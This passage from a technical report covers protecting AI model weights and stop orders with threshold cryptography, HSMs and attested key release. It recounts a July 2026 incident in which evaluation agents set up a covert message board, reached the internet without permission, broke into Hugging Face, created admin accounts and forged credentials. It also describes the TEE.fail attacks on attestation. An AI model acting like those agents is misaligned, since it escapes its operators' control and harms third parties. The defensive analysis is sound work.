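FROST protects well against forgery but less well against blocking. Even a dishonest coordinator working with t − 1 dishonest holders cannot forge a signature, but any holder the coordinator picks can block one by sending a malformed contribution or none at all. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad contribution and start again without them, while other software has to detect a holder who doesn't answer. With a 3-of-5 rule and one silent holder, the lab would lose some time but could still send the order. Connolly and colleagues point to an additional protocol, ROAST, that keeps signing going despite such holders.

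A coordinator can also block a signature by refusing to act. The holders can do without a coordinator by sending their messages directly to each other, if the network between them still works.

Holders must never use a nonce twice. Two Schnorr signatures with the same nonce give two equations with the same two unknowns, the nonce r and the key s, which anyone can solve. In FROST, reuse can let other participants recover the key. Each holder's device must therefore store its nonces between the rounds and delete them afterwards. Restoring the device from an old backup could be dangerous because it could bring back used nonces.

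Round one does not involve the message, so holders could in principle send their commitments in advance, leaving only one exchange for the emergency itself. RFC 9591 does not cover such one-round variants.

Threshold signing divides a key among devices, so it only constrains people if different people control the devices and decide for themselves what each one signs. IPTF's custody guide, published on the website of the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes the usual arrangement at financial institutions. Servers hold the shares. A person approves a transaction on a dashboard, a program called a policy engine checks it against the rules, and the servers then sign. In the guide's example, a bank has a 2-of-3 rule across its compliance, operations and treasury departments. IPTF warns that a compromised policy engine can still release signatures that break the rules. A lab that put five shares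 on five servers run by one team would have the same problem it has with approval software, and would also have to maintain five servers.

### Threshold decryption

Signatures suit stop and restart orders, but loading or reading the weights requires decryption. The key holders can also decrypt jointly. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) includes decryption among the operations for which NIST wants threshold methods.

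One textbook approach uses the same arithmetic as FROST. A storage system encrypts the model weights with a data key, picks a random number k, stores U = k·G next to the file, and uses k·PK to mask the data key. Removing the mask requires s·U, which equals k·PK because both are k·s·G. Each holder computes sᵢ·U with their share, and a recipient combines the results using the Lagrange weights. In the example, holders 1 and 3 send 12·U and 5·U. The recipient computes 10·(12·U) + 8·(5·U) = 160·U, which equals 7·U, and can unmask the data key without learning the secret key s = 7. Practical versions add proofs that each holder computed their part correctly.

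With plain secret sharing, the machine that rebuilds the master key can open every file encrypted under it. Threshold decryption requires the holders to approve each file jointly, because each response they produce can decrypt only one file.

A signed stop order is harmless if it leaks, and the lab may even want to publish it, but whoever receives a data key can copy the weights and keep the key for later. Threshold decryption can't control what the recipient does with the key, which is another reason to release it only to an attested machine and never to a person.

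Joint decryption also does not suit every storage system. Many use a symmetric master key, which both encrypts and decrypts, with a cipher such as AES. AES has many steps that key holders cannot carry out separately and add up afterwards, so decrypting jointly takes much more communication between them. NIST has received proposals for threshold AES from at least two teams. A lab could avoid the problem by adding a public-key layer like the one described above.

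### Renewing shares and replacing holders

A thief could steal one share this year and another next year, so Shamir proposed changing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example, the holders add the line 4x, which is zero at x = 0, to 7 + 5x. The new line is 7 + 9x, and the new shares are 16, 8 and 0. Combining an old share from holder 1 with a new one from holder 3 now gives 10 × 12 + 8 × 0 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of the secret, 7. The holders don't need a dealer, because each can contribute a random line that is zero at x = 0, much as in distributed key generation.

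Renewing the shares does not change the public key, so the lab does not have to update the machines that check its stop orders. When a key holder leaves, the others can renew their shares and issue one to the successor. The departing holder's old share then no longer works with the new ones. Renewal can also replace a lost share, as long as at least t good shares remain.

Even after renewal, however, any t old shares from the same period can still produce the key. Shamir noted that removing a share only works if the departing executive makes it inaccessible even to themselves, which a lab can't verify. If t people who held shares in the same period have since left, the lab should probably create a new key, even though it would then have to distribute a new public key. The same applies if someone steals t shares within one period.

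### The harder case of ECDSA

ECDSA is one of the most common signature algorithms, in web security as well as in cryptocurrencies. It also uses a private key s and a nonce k, but its central equation is

z = k⁻¹(h + r·s)

where h is a hash of the message and r is a public number derived from k·G. Here the signer multiplies the private key by the inverse of the nonce, and both are secret. Adding shares of two secrets gives shares of their sum, but multiplying shares does not simply give usable shares of the product. The holders need an additional protocol to multiply numbers that none of them may see, along with proofs that nobody cheated.

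According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), researchers have extensively studied, and companies have deployed, efficient threshold protocols for both ECDSA and Schnorr, and a recent design reduces threshold ECDSA to two rounds. But more steps leave more room for mistakes, and researchers have found serious flaws in several implementations of threshold ECDSA. Some let one dishonest participant recover the whole key, often because the code left out a check on what the other participants had sent. A lab that chooses its own algorithm for stop orders has little reason to take on this complexity, but it may have to if an existing device or cloud service accepts only ECDSA.

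### Four ways to require several people

A lab can require approval from several people without splitting a key. In a multisignature scheme, each holder signs the command separately with their own ordinary key, and the machine that receives the command counts the valid signatures. Approval software, such as the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, counts approvals and then acts with its own credentials.

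| Method | Is the key ever whole? | Who can see which holders signed? | What must the verifier support? | Can holders be replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Yes, whenever the holders rebuild it | Whoever runs or watches the rebuilding | One ordinary signature | Yes, with new shares of the same key |
| Threshold signature | No, if the holders generated it jointly | The coordinator and usually the other participants | One ordinary signature | Yes, with new shares and the same public key |
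| Multisignature | There is no joint key, only each holder's own | Anyone who receives the command | A list of public keys and a rule for counting | Yes, but every verifier needs the new list |
| Approval software | Yes, in the service that acts on the approvals | Whoever can read the software's log | Whatever the software normally sends | Yes, by changing a setting |

Multisignatures have several advantages for stop orders. The holders can sign at different times and on different devices, without a coordinator or nonces to keep between rounds. If one person fails to respond, the other signatures remain valid. The order shows who approved it, which helps an investigation afterwards. Multisignatures need special verification software, which is a real obstacle on a public blockchain but a smaller one in a lab's own cluster, where the lab already has to install the program that carries out the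 order.

Ordinary HSMs also support multisignatures better than threshold signatures. Porechna says that off-the-shelf HSMs can make ordinary signatures but do not implement the partial computations that threshold signing requires. A lab would need custom firmware or have to keep the key shares in other software, possibly with weaker protection than a single key gets today. IPTF says that threshold signing is slower and more expensive to run than a single HSM, and advises against it where one HSM is good enough.

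Multisignatures work less well than threshold keys when the holders change. If a machine misses an update to the list of public keys, it will still accept a former holder's signature and reject their successor's. A stolen key also stays useful until every machine has removed it, whereas holders of a threshold key can make one stolen share useless by renewing the others. Multisignatures also let everyone see who signed, which may be undesirable because an attacker who knows who approves stop orders knows whom to threaten or deceive.

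Multisignatures can't replace secret sharing or threshold decryption for the weights themselves, because a signature doesn't decrypt anything. Some service would still have to hold the decryption key, which is the same weakness that approval software has. Porechna describes a similar arrangement in digital finance, where a rule engine counts approvals and then signs with a master key, and notes that an attacker who compromises the engine and its key can bypass the whole group.

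### When the algorithm itself fails

Dividing a signing key among more people does not help if someone breaks the signature algorithm. An attacker who can compute the private key from the public key needs no shares, so a 5-of-9 rule gives no more protection against this attack than leaving the key with one person. Shamir's scheme is unusual because its secrecy does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, but the algorithm that uses the shared key nearly always depends on one.

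This became a more immediate concern on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty code. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

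The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether FROST or threshold ECDSA is at risk. Both were already known to be vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem they depend on. The announcement is a strong reason not to build a new custody system around either one alone.

A lab cannot complete the change by itself, because some of the machines that must check its orders belong to cloud companies. It helps that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among the eight companies that backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before the announcement. If a lab waits until someone has broken the old algorithm, an attacker can forge the message that tells machines to trust a new key.

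The deadline for replacing a vulnerable algorithm is earlier for encrypted weights than for signatures. A forged stop order only works while machines still accept the old algorithm. But a thief who copies an encrypted file today can open it years later if a vulnerable public-key algorithm protects the data key. Moving to a new algorithm would not protect the stolen copy.

### Splitting post-quantum keys

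NIST's main post-quantum signature algorithm is ML-DSA, and its keys are much harder to split than Schnorr keys. Its central equation resembles Schnorr's: z = y + c·s₁, where y is the nonce and s₁ is part of the private key. But the signer must then check that the result falls within several limits and, if it doesn't, discard it and retry with a new nonce. One of these checks involves a second secret, s₂. In *TALUS*, Kao and Chang (2026) identify this check as the main difficulty, because the holders must carry it out on a secret that none of them may see, which takes many rounds of messages.

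Existing designs all have drawbacks. An older approach hides the shares under large amounts of random noise, but this increases signatures to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and standard verifiers reject them. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes a method that is compatible with the standard and takes three rounds per attempt. It supports at most six holders, according to co-author Niot's 2025 talk, *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA up to 6 parties*. *Quorus* (2026) works for any number of holders if a majority is honest, but needs at least 16 rounds by Kao and Chang's count.

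Kao and Chang's own design takes two rounds with an honest majority, or one with trusted hardware, for any number of holders. In exchange, each signature leaks a little information about the key, so the holders must replace it after about 16,000 signatures. That would inconvenience a busy payment company but hardly matters for stop orders, since a lab would hope to issue only dozens. The honest-majority version also needs at least 2t − 1 holders, where t is the number who must sign, so it allows a 3-of-5 rule but not a 4-of-5 rule. Kao and Chang's paper replaces an earlier version and discusses other researchers' concurrent attempts to break such schemes, which suggests that the field is still unsettled.

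NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public analysis, and by November 2026 teams had presented 60 previews. These include threshold versions of Schnorr, ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures, and of decryption and key generation. Brandão and Peralta want signatures from the threshold versions of NIST's own algorithms to pass the same checks as ordinary signatures, so that verifiers need not change. In January they expected complete proposals by October 19, but NIST had not confirmed a deadline by November. The process is meant to produce reference material and inform later recommendations, so a lab that needs a threshold standard in time for a 2027 migration will probably not get one from it.

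Post-quantum schemes can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production systems relied on HAWK. One team nevertheless presented a threshold version of it to NIST that autumn. Labs should therefore expect to change algorithms more than once.

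As a precaution, a lab can require two signatures, one from an older algorithm and one from a post-quantum algorithm, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST plans to disallow using its quantum-vulnerable signature algorithms alone by 2035, but Brandão and Peralta note that such hybrids could remain in use. Requiring both signatures raises the risk of blocking a legitimate order, since a fault in either algorithm's software would stop it.

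### Separating group approval from the signature

Porechna, of the digital-asset company EternaX Labs, proposed in July 2026 to stop splitting signature keys. A threshold signature both authenticates the people who approved and proves that there were enough of them. Porechna's "dual gate" separates these two jobs. Each holder signs the request with an ordinary key, using any secure algorithm. The group also produces a joint number, called a seal, from shares of secrets that are independent of the signature algorithm. The verifier requires both the individual signatures and the seal.

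The seal uses Shamir's scheme directly. In advance, the holders jointly create two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which none of them knows. When a request arrives, everyone computes a number x from it with a hash function, and each approving holder uses their shares of k₁ and k₂ to calculate a share of

seal = k₁x + k₂

The verifier checks each contribution against a commitment from the setup and combines t of them with Lagrange weights. Each pair of secrets works for only one request, because two seals from the same pair would give two points on a line and reveal both secrets. The holders therefore prepare many pairs during the setup. For 20 holders and 10,000 requests, each holder has to send about 12 megabytes.

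To change the signature algorithm, each holder registers a new ordinary key, and the rest of the system stays the same. Holders can switch one at a time, although a request is only as safe as the weakest algorithm among its signatures. The dual gate also gives some protection against theft, because an attacker who stole t signing keys, enough to defeat a multisignature, would usually still need the holders' shares, which can be stored elsewhere.

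The idea is attractive for a lab that expects to replace its algorithms, but it fits some of the four powers better than others. Verifiers need special software, and everything that can accept a request must share a record of which pairs of secrets the holders have already used. A single service that releases a decryption key could keep that record. Keeping it consistent across thousands of machines in several companies' data centers would be much harder, especially in an emergency that disrupts the network between them. The lab could have one central service check the seal and then send its own stop order, but whoever controlled that service could stop the model without anyone else's approval. If the supply of secrets ran out, nobody could approve anything until the holders had prepared more.

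So far the dual gate is a proposal with a small demonstration program, and Porechna lists open questions about how to renew the shares without interruption. For stop orders, a multisignature with ML-DSA keys would already give a lab much of the same flexibility, because each holder can change algorithms separately and nobody has to split a key.

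## Hardware that guards keys and checks machines before releasing them

Multisignatures and threshold schemes both require each key holder to store a secret. If the secret is a file on a laptop, anyone who breaks into the laptop can copy it, and the holder may never notice. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally, so a thief must steal the device or gain permission to use it. A lab can also have its key service check each machine before giving it the key that decrypts the weights.

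### Inside a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) generates a key with its own random number generator and can be set never to reveal it, so other computers can only send requests to use the key. To get a signature on a stop order, the lab's software sends the order to the module and receives the signature, but never the key. Decryption works the same way. Better HSMs erase their keys when sensors detect drilling or an abnormal temperature or voltage.

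Owners keep backups because a false alarm or a broken part could destroy the only copy of a key. A module typically exports a key only in encrypted form, for another module to import. The backup needs custody as strict as the original, because anyone who can restore it has a second working module.

Many HSMs can also require several people to unlock a key. The owner issues a set of smart cards, say five, and the module unlocks the key only after people insert any three of them. Some makers split the unlocking secret among the cards with Shamir's scheme. An administrator of the connected server can't change how many cards the module needs.

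On many devices, however, the cards only unlock the key. Once three people have unlocked it, the connected software can request any number of signatures until someone locks it again. A lab that wants three people to approve every stop order would have to lock the key after each one.

A module also carries out any properly authorized request, even a mistaken one. It usually receives a short hash of the order and has no screen on which the card holders could read the order. If the software that passes orders to the module substitutes a different one, the module signs the substitute.

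### Encrypting the weights in two layers

HSMs are too slow to encrypt terabytes of weights, so a lab would use one only for the master key and encrypt the weights on ordinary processors. In this technique, called envelope encryption, the lab's software picks a random data key, usually 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it. It then sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the master key and sends it back. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the weights and erases the unencrypted one. To decrypt the weights later, someone must first send the encrypted data key to the HSM to be decrypted.

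AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one message, so software has to split a two-terabyte weight file into at least 30 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed a cipher's limits, especially if a lab encrypts many models with the same key.

The two layers let a lab change either the master key or the data keys. Changing the master key is quick because the HSM only decrypts each data key with the old master key and encrypts it with the new one. This replaces a few dozen bytes per file and leaves the weights alone. But a data key that someone has already obtained still works, because the encryption on the weights hasn't changed.

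Replacing a data key means encrypting the weights again. One processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). At that rate, two terabytes would take under two and a half minutes, though reading and writing the file would probably take longer than the encryption. Finding every old copy is harder. The old key still decrypts any copy that the lab misses or that a thief took earlier.

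Destroying the master key has a wider effect, making every encrypted copy that depends on it unreadable at once, including backups the lab has forgotten, unless somebody has kept the data key or a backup of the master key. The lab sets the scope in advance by choosing which copies share a master key. With a separate master key for each data center, it could cut off new loads at one site without affecting the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies with one key, because a thief who gets the key can open all of them. However, more master keys mean more modules, cards and backups to look after, and more chances to lose one.

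### Releasing a key to a machine that has proved itself

A server needs the data key to load a model, and an ordinary key service gives that key to any account with permission. Attested key release also checks the machine before releasing the key. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes as separating three roles: one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. For a lab that rents servers, these parties would be the cloud company, the chip maker and the lab.

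The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts, and the hardware computes hashes of the software in it. These are called measurements, and changing any part of the software changes them.
2. The environment creates a temporary key pair. It keeps the private key and puts the public key into an attestation, which the hardware signs.
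3. It sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature, which traces back to the chip maker, and compares the measurements with the lab's policy.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key with the master key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
6. The environment recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

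All these messages pass through ordinary programs on the server, which the cloud company controls. The temporary key pair keeps those programs from reading the data key. It also stops someone from using a genuine machine's attestation to get the data key, because only that machine can decrypt the reply.

The weights must then move from the main processor to the AI accelerators. In the design that Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel processor and NVIDIA's B200 accelerators each produce an attestation, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. NVIDIA supports this protection across up to eight accelerators in one machine, with encrypted links. A model spread over several machines also needs protection on the network between them. Asad and Grunseid describe this as structurally harder and did not measure it.

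A matching measurement proves only that the machine is running the software the lab approved. The attestation is still valid if that software has a bug that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code and check that the finished program matches it, ideally by building it independently and comparing the results. Otherwise, an intruder in the build system could add a leak before the lab approves the measurement, and every later check would pass.

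### Published designs

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for this kind of protection when the hardware was just reaching the market. OpenAI wanted accelerators that could attest to being genuine, and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the accelerator. Each accelerator would also have its own cryptographic identity, so that only authorized parties' machines could decrypt the weights. OpenAI cautioned that the technology was "still nascent" and could not be expected to be flawless, given the vulnerabilities already found in the CPU equivalent.

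The proposal also explained why labs can't simply copy older forms of key custody. The organizations at the root of web security can keep their most important keys permanently offline, in guarded modules, split with Shamir's scheme. But most of the value of model weights comes from using them online, so machines have to decrypt them every day.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic turned the idea into a reference design, though they don't say that Anthropic runs its models this way. For the most dangerous models, they go further than OpenAI and suggest that a lab might deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of training. If training happens outside a protected environment, they suggest destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the lab has encrypted a copy for use. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar project with the company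 Tinfoil, which packages the weights in encrypted containers for use on somebody else's machines.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and uses attestation mainly to protect users' data. Apple publishes the software its servers run and records the software's measurements in a public log. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log. In a design for protecting weights, the key service makes this check. The public log is worth copying, because it would let outsiders see when a lab approved new software for handling its weights.

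Cohere, an AI company, sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which neither the cloud company nor Cohere should be able to read customers' prompts. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a separate Intel service checks the attestations, so the operator doesn't control the check. However, Intel also makes some of the processors being checked. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an overview of such services, concludes that users can't yet fully verify any of them.

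### What the protection costs

Recent measurements suggest that this protection need not make models much slower, which might otherwise lead labs to reject it. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) tested NVIDIA's older H100 accelerators. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, has published its own figure.

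| Source | Accelerators and work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell, inference | About 2% at best |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, inference | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, inference | About 3% |
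| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference with unadapted software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The protection adds about 12 microseconds to every command the processor sends to the accelerator, but it barely slows the calculations. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text. With protection on, a step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, protection added only 4% to the time. This explains why the same hardware can lose under 1% or more than a third of its speed, depending on the software.

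Training loses more performance than inference because the accelerators constantly exchange results over encrypted links. A loss of 10–13% is substantial for a lab that spends billions on computing, so labs will probably protect inference first. That would leave the weights exposed while researchers train and study the model.

In an emergency, how quickly a model restarts matters more than how fast it runs afterwards. Protected transfers to an accelerator run at about 10 gigabytes a second, so filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take about 18 seconds, and several accelerators can load at once. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting the protected environment take. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found that swapping models is slower with protection on. A lab should time a full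 restart itself, with every machine requesting a key from the key service at once.

### Whoever writes the policy

The key service releases the data key to any machine that satisfies the policy, so whoever can edit the policy can get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the lab's administrator account at a cloud company. Without breaking any of the cryptography, the intruder finds the encrypted weights, adds themselves to the list of those allowed to decrypt and asks for the key.

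Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service:

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It can often check attestations already | Someone who controls the lab's account or the cloud company can change the policy |
| A machine that belongs to the lab | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The lab has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the cloud |
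| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves the environment | It is hard to build, and the key may be lost at shutdown if the environment has no permanent storage |

They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the last option. It protects best against theft but worst against blocking, because a power failure could make the weights unreadable unless the lab has made other arrangements for the key.

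Requiring several people to approve use of the master key does little if one administrator can approve new software for the machines that receive data keys. Such a policy change can expose the weights, so the lab should require at least as many people to approve it as to read the weights directly. For example, card holders could sign each version of the policy, and the key service could reject unsigned versions. An administrator who can replace the key service's software might still remove that check, so the software needs the same protection.

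Whenever the lab replaces approved software to fix a flaw, it also has to remove the old version from the policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to get at the decrypted weights.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an intruder far fewer opportunities to request a key. The lab can also prevent new loads simply by keeping the service offline, although copies already in memory keep running. But if a data center loses power at night, somebody has to bring the key service back online before the model can restart.

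### The 2025 attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. SC Media reported that they extracted secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors, using cheap equipment and physical access to a server. These included attestation keys, which are used to prove that a machine is genuine. With such a key, the researchers could run work on NVIDIA accelerators outside the protected environment and still pass attestation.

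A stolen attestation key undermines key release because the key service can check only a machine's signed statement. Someone with the stolen key can falsely claim to be running approved software on protected hardware, receive the data key and decrypt the weights on an unprotected machine.

In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the research extended an earlier attack to newer processors, including the Xeon 6 line, which included the processor in Asad and Grunseid's test machine. Intel said it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

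Their position is defensible for a customer who mainly worries about remote hackers or other tenants of the same cloud. It is much harder to defend if the customer distrusts the company that owns the data center, as Habryka did in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that RAND's top two levels call for protected environments that can withstand physical attacks, which the chip makers don't promise. The lab would have to supply that protection with guards, cameras and locked cages, or by owning the data center.

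A lab can reduce the danger by releasing keys only to specific machines it has registered. An attacker would then need access to one of those machines, and could no longer buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to pass as part of the lab's cluster. The staff who maintain the registered machines would still have that access. This approach is close to OpenAI's 2024 idea of giving accelerators individual identities.

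Attackers don't always need physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and a flaw Google discovered in 2025 that let people load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and an attestation can show which version a machine has. The key service should therefore refuse to release keys to outdated machines, although a strict rule could lock out much of a cluster on the day a new flaw becomes public.

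A lab that runs a model on more than one type of chip also has to check the protection on each, since a thief can target the type with the weakest protection. Attested release is worth having despite these weaknesses. Without it, a stolen administrator account may be enough to decrypt the weights from anywhere, whereas TEE.fail requires physical access to a server.

### The signing key that Microsoft failed to retire

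Microsoft lost control of a key that it used to sign login tokens. A token is a signed message that identifies a user to other services, so anyone with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, linked to the Chinese government, began doing this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group broke into email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

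The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Microsoft had meant to retire the signing key used in the intrusion in March 2021. It replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing them altogether, which left it open to abuse of the old keys. Microsoft had already automated the process for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, and it had no alarm to warn staff about the age of active keys.

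The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing the keys for consumer and business accounts in one common list, but it had not adequately updated the token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Business email systems therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. A lab could make the same mistake if it created separate keys for stop and restart orders but its machines accepted either key for both.

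The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft when it noticed unusual access to its mail in June. It used detailed logs, which Microsoft sold as a premium feature at the time, and an alert that the department's staff had written. Microsoft took about ten more days to realize that somebody was forging tokens. After revoking the key, Microsoft also had to clear stored data from other systems that might still have trusted the key.

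By March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key during its creation. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the key probably came from a file saved when a signing system crashed, but it never found such a file containing the key. It corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep access logs for important keys while each key is active and for at least two years afterwards.

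The Board also recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month, and keeping them in isolated storage, in HSMs where feasible. It believed each measure it recommended would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Nobody knows how the key was stolen, so it is impossible to say whether an HSM would have prevented the theft. But an HSM that generated the key internally would have made copying it much harder, and a thief with access to the module would have needed to keep that access to continue forging tokens. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at the scale of some cloud services, but scale is not a good reason for a lab that signs a few stop orders a year to go without them.

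Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its token signing keys into protected hardware with automatic key replacement, and its consumer signing service into protected virtual machines. Microsoft reported that by November 2025 it had also moved about 95% of the signing machines for its business login service.

A lab could be tempted to put off replacing the key for its stop orders, as Microsoft did. Each new key has to reach every machine that checks the orders, and a mistake could leave some machines rejecting a genuine order. Automating the process and testing it on a few machines first would reduce that risk. The lab could also add an alarm for keys that get too old, at almost no cost.

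## How a stop order reaches running models

A stop order with valid signatures has no effect until it reaches the machines running the model. A complete stop has seven steps. People or software detect a problem, someone decides to stop the model, and an authenticated order goes out. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, cancels the jobs, and the machines halt their copies of the model. The lab then confirms that every copy has halted and blocks a restart.

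Keys can secure part of nearly every step. But in the best documented case, OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident, the delays had other causes. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
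| July 5 | Responders find that an intruder has taken over a software service in the research environment, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks the evaluation from running at all |
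| July 23 | By this date OpenAI has reports that all the model family's workloads are shut down, and has locked down the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down an overlooked checkpoint from the same family |

### From alarm to decision

The June 27 alert came from a tool that had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks one network port after another for a way into other machines. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents, copies of a model working on tasks with tools, were misusing Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages. The agents used it as a message board and as a route into the network. The responders therefore knew the alert was genuine,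 but the on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Their advice may have seemed more reasonable then than it does now, since models in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software and a port sweep could look like part of the exercise.

One team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 compromise did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

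A monitoring system can sign its alerts and logs, which makes it hard for an intruder to forge an alert or alter the logs undetected. This only helps if the monitor is running. OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

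A signature shows who approved a decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone requests a stop. The run on June 27 would have continued however many signatures a stop required, because the people who investigated the alert had decided not to stop the run.

A stop that day might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in later runs, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the evaluations. To prevent it, OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluations off until it understood how the agents were communicating.

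### What the order covers

A stop order should carry a date and a serial number as well as a signature, so that nobody can save an old order and send it again after the lab has restarted the model.

The order must also identify what to stop, which could be one run, every run of an evaluation, every copy of a model, or every model trained from it. The signature guarantees that the key holders approved the target, but they may have chosen one that is too narrow. OpenAI kept widening its target in July, from active evaluation runs to the whole evaluation, then the model family, and then the main model's training and its derivatives. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

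OpenAI is now developing software that can find and halt evaluation workloads across the company by type of workload, agent or task. That suggests its responders could not easily do so in July. A lab that wants to sign stop orders needs the same kind of software, because a machine can carry out an order only if it can identify the workloads the order covers.

### Schedulers and machines

Machines in a large cluster fail often, so the scheduler usually restarts any job that dies. If a stop order reaches only the machines, the scheduler may start the model again within minutes. An order sent only to the scheduler can miss programs that someone started another way.

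This second problem arose in July, when models had started some of the programs that OpenAI had to stop. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs as a unit) that models had created. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. An order that covered only the jobs on OpenAI's own list could have left those pods running.

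Each machine can check an order with the public key, as long as its checking program is intact. By July 19 agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster, partly with forged credentials. An administrator can generally change what a cluster's machines run, including the program that checks stop orders. OpenAI reinstalled the software on machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. A lab therefore needs a way to cut power or network connections from outside the cluster, using equipment that the cluster's administrators can't control.

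OpenAI also initially blocked all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment. This limits what a running copy can do to other companies, even if the lab hasn't found that copy yet, but it doesn't stop the copy from running. Responders can impose the block in minutes, while they are still working out which copies to stop.

### Confirming that every copy has stopped

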